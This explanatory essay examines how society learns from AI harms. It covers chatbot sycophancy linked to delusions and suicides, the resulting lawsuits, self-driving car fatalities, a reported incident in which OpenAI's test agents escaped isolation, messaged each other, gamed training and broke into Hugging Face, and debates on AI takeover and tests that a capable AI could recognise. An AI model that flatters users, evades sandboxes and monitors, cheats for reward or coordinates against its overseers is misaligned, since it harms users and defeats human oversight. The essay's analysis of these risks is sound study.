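In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, so a group of 800 million would normally have more than 200,000 new cases annually. If chatbots caused another 5,000, the total would rise by just over 2%, which is too little to show clearly in any country's health statistics. The individual cases would also be hard to identify because psychosis has many other causes, just as it was hard to identify the miscarriages that thalidomide probably caused.

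A better study would follow similar people who differed in how heavily they used chatbots, or compare users who happened to receive more or less flattering versions of the same model. Technology companies routinely make the second kind of comparison when choosing features, and they also have the conversation logs. The companies that families are suing therefore hold much of the best evidence, as the firms that sold leaded petrol once held the research on it.

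For now, it is reasonable to believe that chatbots reinforce delusions and have made some people's illnesses worse. No one knows how often they cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and what it added

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company promised to treat excessive praise of users as a reason to block future launches.

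That was fast, but the fault was older than the update, since Tan had gone to hospital four months earlier. Many customers also enjoyed the fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days, and did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of frontier AI, think this kind of repair is too shallow. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast it with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers traced the fire to probable causes such as damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe. AI developers, they argue, retrain a misbehaving chatbot until it misbehaves less often, without finding out exactly what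 went wrong inside it. This criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which identified the training signals that had made the flattery worse. But as Yudkowsky and Soares say, sycophancy was still a problem months later, so the company had not removed its cause.

Suicides put more pressure on the companies. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, fell in love with a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. He died in February 2024, after telling the character he could come home to it and getting an encouraging reply. His mother sued that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November. California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for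 responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI also consulted more than 170 clinicians, and said in October 2025 that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in mental-health conversations by 65 to 80%. That figure measures the model's replies and doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm, which is harder to determine.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's answer

Lawsuits have continued. In July 2026, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

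Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. These eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to hurt themselves or others. All eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

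The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which may spare them the hardest part of a family's case, connecting ChatGPT with one person's death. A state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was, even if doctors never settle what caused any particular illness. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) cites as precedent an $18 billion settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accepted in August over harm to children.

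OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, but that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits on content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or practical tasks, and that they average under 15 minutes a day.

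The request for common rules is reasonable, since a teenager can easily switch to a less careful chatbot. The average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT is a weaker defence, because the lawsuits are about heavy users. If one teenager in a hundred spent two hours a day on it and the rest spent 13 minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

### Two accidents with self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates American air crashes, used the car's records to find out why.

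The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, including as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised an emergency, it waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and the backup driver was looking at her phone.

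Uber stopped its road tests immediately and resumed them nine months later with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It sold the self-driving division in 2020. The backup driver, who was the last safeguard in the system, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it had weakened several of the system's other safeguards.

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified this as a side collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

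California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because, state officials said, the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and corrected the software in 950 cars. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Investigators could find the cause in both accidents because the injury was immediate and the cars had recorded what their software did. Chatbots also keep logs of conversations, but these do not show what happened in the user's mind. California could also easily stop Cruise because the company needed a permit to put a driverless car on the road, while nobody needs a permit to release a chatbot.

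### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, but they got around the restrictions, exchanged messages, went online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine, that the research organisation METR counted 1,206 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They obtained passwords and some private data from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

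OpenAI had several chances to stop them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, assembled this sequence from the company's disclosures:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff decided that the test could continue |
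| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, made partial repairs and restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, stopped training and found one last version still running |

The intrusion injured nobody, so it was closer to a near miss than an early harm. It spread over 64 days, which gave people time to respond, but those who saw the first signs did not get word to those who could act. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know that agents had been communicating since May.

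OpenAI also found causes in how it had trained and tested the models. During training, some agents had cheated on tasks and received high scores for it, which made cheating more likely later. The hacking test was also very hard. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve a task kept going and tried riskier things. Some agents wrote that the intrusion was unethical and took no part, while others dropped their objections after another agent told them to proceed.

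### Why OpenAI called it a "warning shot"

A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. OpenAI used the phrase because the agents had evaded technical controls, worked together without permission and taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company expected other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

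The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It delayed its next model, Astra, though a version was in public use by November. It also announced lasting changes:

- Stronger barriers separate test computers from the internet and from other internal networks.
- Monitors must read the written reasoning of powerful models during training and tests that involve tools.
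- Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Training now rewards models for saying that a task is broken, or for stopping safely.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. The rule about pausing directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June, and under it staff no longer need to prove that a test is dangerous before they stop it.

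Other developers also learned from the incident. Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta disclosed another. This resembled the way aviation shares accident findings, but it was voluntary and on a smaller scale.

### Was it a new kind of danger?

Many critics think the phrase "warning shot" flatters OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues call the incident a series of ordinary failures by managers, who set the goals, loosened the safeguards and restarted the tests after an alarm. They see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They also worry that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" behaviour will build the company's legal defence for it. In Muncaster's article, the security specialist Cris Thomas lists the decisions that led to the breach and concludes that humans made them.

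In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) accuses journalists and researchers of repeating a story that helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* also advises separating the evidence from the marketing, although he accepts that the agents acted with considerable autonomy. Two researchers told Scientific American that OpenAI should have isolated the test better.

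OpenAI's own results give these critics considerable support. When the company repeated the hacking test with the protections that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company's monitoring system would have alerted staff over a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes a good case against playing the incident down. It grants that OpenAI may have set up the test badly, but argues that the agents pursued their assigned goal in a way nobody wanted, which is what researchers mean by a misaligned AI. Higgins goes too far when he says the agents were coordinating as instructed, since OpenAI had not enabled communication in many of these environments. But he is right that outsiders can't check everything, because METR's investigation did not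 cover how well the safeguards worked.

Both explanations can be true. At Los Alamos, someone chose to hold the reflector by hand, and the plutonium was still dangerous. But the critics' warning about blame is important, because investigators who blame only the machine could stop too early, as those who blamed the Comet pilot at Rome did.

### Who has been hurt

The first X-ray workers burned their own hands, and Orville Wright broke his leg. With AI, the people who fall ill or die are mostly users, such as Tan and Setzer, or bystanders, such as Herzberg. Developers have lost money and jobs, but their work rarely puts them in physical danger. Some of the motivation to prevent harm, which the pioneers got from their own injuries, therefore has to come from lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity.

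The Hugging Face incident was a partial exception, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and a company has a strong reason to fix a fault that exposes its own secrets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the breach hit another AI company and not ordinary people. Hugging Face had the skill to detect the intrusion and work out that an AI agent was probably behind it, whereas a hospital or a small business might have noticed much later.

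### What a warning shot needs in order to work

Researchers who want to halt the race to superintelligence have proposed conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action. It must happen and be *timely*, meaning early enough to prevent something worse. It should be *visceral*, so that people feel its importance, and *sudden*, because they get used to harms that grow slowly. It should surprise them enough to change their minds. They must also attribute it to AI, want to restrain AI development in response, and have a workable policy ready.

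Cyberattacks show why it matters whether a harm is visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

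The recent AI harms meet some of these conditions and fail others:

| Condition | Chatbot harms | Self-driving accidents | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral | Yes, above all when a child dies | Yes | Only partly, as it injured nobody |
| Sudden | No, cases accumulated over years | Yes | Yes, to the public |
| Attributed to AI | Disputed | Yes | Yes, though critics blame managers |
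| Policy ready | Partly, such as parental controls | Yes, suspending a permit | For the company, more than for governments |

Whether any of them was timely depends on what happens next. The condition about restraint is also narrow, because it assumes that slowing AI development is the right response. Someone who only wants companies to isolate their tests properly could consider the Hugging Face incident a success without being hostile to AI.

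*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several dramatic events that passed almost unnoticed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90% of the work in a series of attacks. Over the following months, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. Neither case led to much action in Washington. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident got more attention partly because OpenAI itself said it mattered, whereas lesser-known security firms had described the Mexican attacks. This is plausible, but the incidents also differed in that people directed the earlier attacks, while nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

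### The comparison with COVID-19

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a huge shock would produce a sensible response, and their main example is COVID-19. Before 2020, specialists had warned that dangerous viruses sometimes escape from laboratories, and they were especially worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists do and which have brought little benefit. By August 2025, gain-of-function research was continuing largely without restriction around the world, and the subject had become more political.

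The COVID-19 pandemic killed at least 15 million people, so its harm was certainly visceral. But its origin was uncertain, and a government that doesn't know where a virus came from can always favor the explanation that requires it to do less. A pandemic that someone created with AI could present the same problem, because investigators might never learn that AI had helped. Such a pandemic might even increase support for AI, which companies would offer as a way to design vaccines.

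Scientists produced effective Covid-19 vaccines within a year, and by 2025 the United States had begun to withdraw public funding from gain-of-function research. People quickly learned how to treat and prevent the disease, but they did much less to prepare for the next pandemic, even though better ventilation, mask stockpiles and sewage monitoring would help whatever its origin.

A shock can also lead to action against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had not carried them out, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for it. The technical lessons of such a disaster might not apply to a much stronger AI.

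### Does it take a disaster?

Many people who follow AI policy assume that governments will do nothing serious until AI kills a large number of people, and some hope for such an event. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 offer some support for this assumption, since both followed disasters.

Their opponents reply that concern about AI has grown quickly without a catastrophe, and that lost jobs could also create pressure for action. They think most people have not paid attention to the danger, which is easier to correct than indifference. They also think past disasters are a poor guide. Politicians could usually wait to act because the victims were other people, but an AI that killed everyone would kill politicians too. Governments also understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

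The nuclear example supports only half of this argument. It shows that people can understand a danger in advance, but also that understanding it does not ensure restraint. The governments that first understood the danger responded by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but could not agree on how.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence that people can act before anyone dies. The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the campaigner Connor Leahy told Fortune, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Within two weeks, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and fifteen state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI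 startup* (2026) describes further demands in September, and by November the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating. These are inquiries rather than rules, so they may still have no effect.

Whoever is right, it helps to draft a remedy before the shock arrives, as the sponsors of both drug bills did. Some people are already trying this with AI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands go well beyond protecting ChatGPT's users and would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that those models are aligned with human values.

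## Can trial and error work for AI that could overpower its makers?

People have been able to respond to all the harms AI has caused so far. OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and California could take Cruise's driverless taxis off the road. Aaron Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on this, because a society can learn only from errors that leave it functioning. Some researchers think that if AI could overpower its makers, its first serious failure would leave nobody able to respond.

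The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main concern is *alignment*, or giving an AI goals that lead it to act as people would want. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that people must get alignment right on the *first critical try*, meaning the first time AI systems are able to disempower humanity and nobody could correct a failure. Yudkowsky accepted that people could learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to learn from a system that had killed everyone.

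Yudkowsky came to believe that many AI researchers had misunderstood him. On 4 May 2026 he posted a longer explanation, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), built around three historical failures that did not involve AI.

### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could go there to repair it, but the designers had foreseen problems like this and built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update meant to manage the battery better. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

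Viking 1 shows that a repair system can itself break. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but do not remove its weight, so it falls if they fail. AI developers likewise rely on being able to retrain a model or shut it down, which works only while the model cannot or does not interfere.

The loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, shows a different problem with new technology, which is that experience with similar things may leave out the one condition that matters. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing and an excellent understanding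 of the physics. But this was the spacecraft's first flight, and no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. They had underground railways and even air conditioning, and he thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. Planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take between three days and a week to get through, which would give France time to bring up troops. Commanders ignored some war games suggesting that the Germans might succeed there. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly, and France fell. French generals had learned from the previous war, and they presumably learned something from this defeat as well, but too late to use it.

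Yudkowsky calls this difficulty *ruin*, after the gambler who bets everything, loses, and has nothing left to bet. A whole project can face ruin even if most of its steps allow mistakes. An ordinary shoe start-up can try many designs, but it cannot start again if it runs out of money. France could lose many skirmishes and recover, but if it lost the war, it could not recover in time to fight that war better.

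These examples show that having only one chance is a handicap, but they don't show how often it leads to failure. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, also succeeded. Yudkowsky chose failures, so his cases have the same selection problem as a collection of early warnings that proved right.

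A former aerospace engineer offered less selective figures in the comments. Until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, very small satellites that students often build, never made contact after launch or lost it within days. The share later fell to around 20%, which the engineer attributed mostly to companies launching many copies of one design and to teams buying parts with a record of earlier flights. First attempts often fail, but experience with similar equipment can prevent many of the failures.

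### Why a safe test is never quite the real thing

Yudkowsky's central claim is that people can learn only from experiments that someone survives, so they must experiment on AI that could not kill everyone and use the results to predict the behaviour of AI that could. However carefully they design the tests, he argues, the dangerous AI will differ from the AI they tested in being able to kill everyone.

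That difference matters if the AI can notice it. Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending a man ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. He may repay the ten dollars because he is honest, or because ten dollars is not worth stealing. In another example, the philosophers of a Greek city try to raise a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching, and adults punish him when he misbehaves, but nobody will be able to punish him once he rules the city.

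Successful tests are weaker evidence of how an AI will behave in use if it can recognise a test than they are for an ordinary machine. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explained the difference in a comment on *Irretrievability*. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy that weighs as much as an astronaut, because the capsule behaves the same way with either. But suppose its software contained a setting that was always 1 during tests and 0 when people were aboard, that much of the program depended on this setting, and that nobody could read the code. A hundred successful tests would then be weak evidence about the first crewed flight. Developers of an AI that can recognise a test are in a similar position.

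Kokotajlo added that an AI might change even if it had never deceived anyone. If thousands of copies of a model were doing research and arguing with one another, they would come across ideas that had not appeared in any test, and some of these might change their goals.

Building up slowly doesn't automatically help, but small tests are useful if a well-supported theory connects them to the large case. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. One commenter noted that if people are worried about a bomb of a certain size, setting off one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large will not reassure them, because the danger may begin only at full size. The physicists needed a reason to think the large bomb was safe, and Hans Bethe's calculations gave them one.

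*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, argues that the danger does not depend on an AI improving itself too fast for anyone to react. By analogy, the German army entered France one battalion at a time, but France still had no chance to rebuild its forts between battalions. Rapid self-improvement, which many people associate with Yudkowsky's argument, would make matters worse.

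Others hope that several superintelligent AIs would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky expects them to bargain and divide the gains, leaving people with nothing. He also argues that a plan to have AIs police each other would have to work the first time, which holds even if he is wrong about the bargaining.

He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods. In his view, good engineers succeed at projects that allow no second chance mainly because they refuse most of them. If someone asked aerospace engineers to make a contagious virus that stopped ageing, they would refuse, because they could tell it was a bad idea without infecting the world's population.

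### Engineers and alchemists

People can correct an error only if they survive it and know what to change. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with the fatal Apollo 1 fire, which broke out during a rehearsal on the ground.

NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They found that a door had worn the insulation off the damaged wiring, and that the cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained materials that burned easily. The crew could not open the hatch without first releasing the cabin pressure, and the controls for doing so were behind the fire. NASA could change each of these things. Later Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and the crew of the failed attempt, Apollo 13, got home alive.

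Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the engineers with medieval alchemists, who watched their colleagues go mad from poisoning. The alchemists did not know mercury was responsible, so they did not know what to stop using. Both groups made fatal mistakes, but Apollo 1 was already so close to a working spacecraft that the engineers could learn from its failure how to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares place AI developers with the alchemists. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of designing its reasoning part by part, and they usually cannot trace an unwanted action to the equivalent of a worn wire.

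The comparison is a good one, but it sets the standard too high. X-ray workers greatly reduced their injuries decades before anyone could explain how radiation damages DNA. They only had to learn that the rays, not static electricity, caused the burns, and that lead blocked the rays. An alchemist who noticed that only the people heating mercury went mad could have protected himself without knowing modern chemistry. AI developers may not need a complete theory of how their models think, but they do need to identify the causes of problems well enough for their fixes to last. OpenAI's trouble with flattery in ChatGPT suggests that they often cannot do this yet.

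Better tools for examining how a model works internally could help. Kokotajlo said that much of his remaining hope rested on such tools, because people who catch an AI planning something dangerous can turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, since a company that caught its model doing this might carry on anyway for fear that a rival would overtake it. NASA did stop to rebuild the Apollo cabin, even though it was also in a race.

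### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the idea more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He began by pointing out that a critical try is not necessarily a cause for concern. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison will not learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano could be a critical try for all of humanity and still be reasonable.

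Carlsmith also pointed out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They did so by practising in situations where less was at stake, until they had good reason to be confident. The worry about AI is that such practice will not teach people enough. That may be true, but it does not follow from the fact that a failure would be final, so it needs its own argument.

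A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that "one-shot" adds nothing if it only means irreversible, since every threat of extinction is irreversible. Kokotajlo's comment gives the best answer, which is to separate "critical" from "first". A try is *critical* if failure would be unacceptable. How far it counts as a *first* try depends on how much it differs from earlier ones. The eleventh flight of a capsule that has already carried ten crews safely is critical for the people on board but hardly a first try. Deflecting a large asteroid would be critical for everyone, but with enough warning people could practise on other asteroids far from Earth. The dangerous tries are those that are both critical and very unlike anything before them.

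Carlsmith defined that point as when AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Once AI has this ability, people can no longer rely on its being too weak to take over and must rely on its choosing not to. He distinguished four ways AI could gain this advantage, treating copies of a model that share the same goals as one agent.

| Type of advantage | What could disempower humanity | What might prevent it |
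|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Spreading power widely and improving defences |
| Coordination | Several agents working together | Relying less on AI to restrain AI, and keeping agents from communicating secretly |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power separately within a short period | Very hard to prevent, since the agents need not communicate |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seeking power separately over a long period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

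Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. But success could leave people dependent on AIs to protect them from other AIs. It may take a superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, and people may also need such AIs in their armies and to supervise other AIs. If people depend on AIs for all these defences, the AIs could overpower them by acting together, even if no single AI could do so.

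AI agents might not need a plan to rebel together. A war could give many of them an opportunity to seize power at the same moment, or one agent's rebellion could encourage others to join in. The time between escapes matters a great deal. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they may not have time to if the escapes are only days apart.

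Developers may not recognise the first critical try when it comes. Carlsmith notes that an AI's chance of taking over will probably not jump from zero to certainty, so there may be a series of systems, each somewhat more likely to succeed than the last. NASA knew the date of its Moon landing and could decide beforehand whether it was ready, but AI developers might pass the critical point during a routine upgrade without noticing.

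Carlsmith's definition leaves out some ways of losing control. A commenter argued that people might be able to stop a harmful process but unwilling to do so. Companies and governments that depend on AI might be in this position long before any AI could defeat them. Even so, Carlsmith's definition is more useful than Yudkowsky's for deciding what to do. Under it, people can prepare for the moment of danger, and can also delay or partly avoid it by limiting how much power AI systems have.

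### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky's original list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with much of it. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and he agreed that people would have to get the first critical try right. But he said Yudkowsky often conflated this with a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand.

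Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot, for several reasons:

- They can study deception directly by building weaker systems that deceive people, and testing ways to detect it.
- Developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, so no single step has to carry a model from low intelligence to very high intelligence.
- An AI would find it hard to hide its abilities through years of training, because training favours models that do impressive things.
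- AI will probably be able to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and people usually find it easier to check a good idea than to come up with one.

The argument about hidden abilities is weaker than the others. Training may stop a model from hiding its abilities, but a model that performs as well as possible could still conceal its goals. Christiano himself said that at some level of ability, models with very different goals would all behave well in training, because doing so would help them keep their influence.

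Christiano also argued that companies can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will make them solve it until it is too late. Makers of most other technologies have to solve the hard problems, because an aeroplane that doesn't fly is no use to anyone. He thought this difference made the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder. The earlier history supports him. Chernobyl's engineers had measured the flaw in their reactor's control rods more than two years before the explosion, but the reactor produced electricity well enough without a repair.

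Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's phrase played down the importance of trial and error on systems that are not yet critical. In a 2026 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that each level of AI ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can change this probability substantially by what they do with weaker systems. They can study how to align and control these systems, use them for research, and strengthen the world's defences. This process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem over to AIs that can manage it from then on. How much the preparation helps depends on how long people have at each level, whether they use the time well, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

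Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied any of this. One of them wrote that if a painter asks whether she will sell enough pictures to pay the rent, telling her that selling pictures brings in money doesn't answer her question. NASA would have done much worse without its ground tests, but it still lost the Mars Observer.

This defence is fair to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2026, but it also shows what he left out. Most of the critics he seems to have in mind accept that there is only a single chance, yet he spends many pages on people who supposedly reject this, calling some of them "disaster monkeys". On whether people will learn enough, he mostly asserts that the step to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a NASA test chamber to space. He says little about the plan many researchers rely on most, using moderately capable AIs to solve alignment for stronger ones,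 though several commenters asked for his answer to it. The history of space probes is not enough to show that this plan is bad. It may still be bad, because AI may speed up building stronger models more easily than making them safe, and because people would have to trust the AIs that did the work.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that the dangerous situation will arise in the form Yudkowsky imagines. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that its effects may be large, but they expect it to spread over decades and people to correct its faults along the way. They also think people can keep control of it without a scientific breakthrough.

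Narayanan and Kapoor base this largely on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars learned through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but they took more than two decades because each round of driving had to be safe enough for the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow progress for AI in general wherever errors have serious consequences.

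One of their examples supports both sides. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had found. Yudkowsky warns about exactly this problem, a test that differs from real use in a way nobody notices. But people found the error and could correct it, because the tool had no power to stop them.

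Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep it that way. They expect AI's abilities to go on growing, but they think people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They are sceptical of relying on alignment, which they see as leaving safety decisions to the AI itself. They prefer controls from other kinds of engineering, including:

- audits before and during use
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit
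- giving each system only the access it needs for its task
- making actions reversible wherever possible.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It also argues that an AI foolish enough to follow an order too literally, with disastrous results, would already have failed in less important work. On the web annotation site Hypothesis, a reader objected that a superintelligent AI might talk its way into a position of power. Behaving well in small jobs would help it earn the trust to do so.

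Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can control AI, partly because they predict that it will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. As tests, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that these predictions are already failing. If the critique is right, AI will be harder to control than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, especially if it can talk people into harmful decisions.

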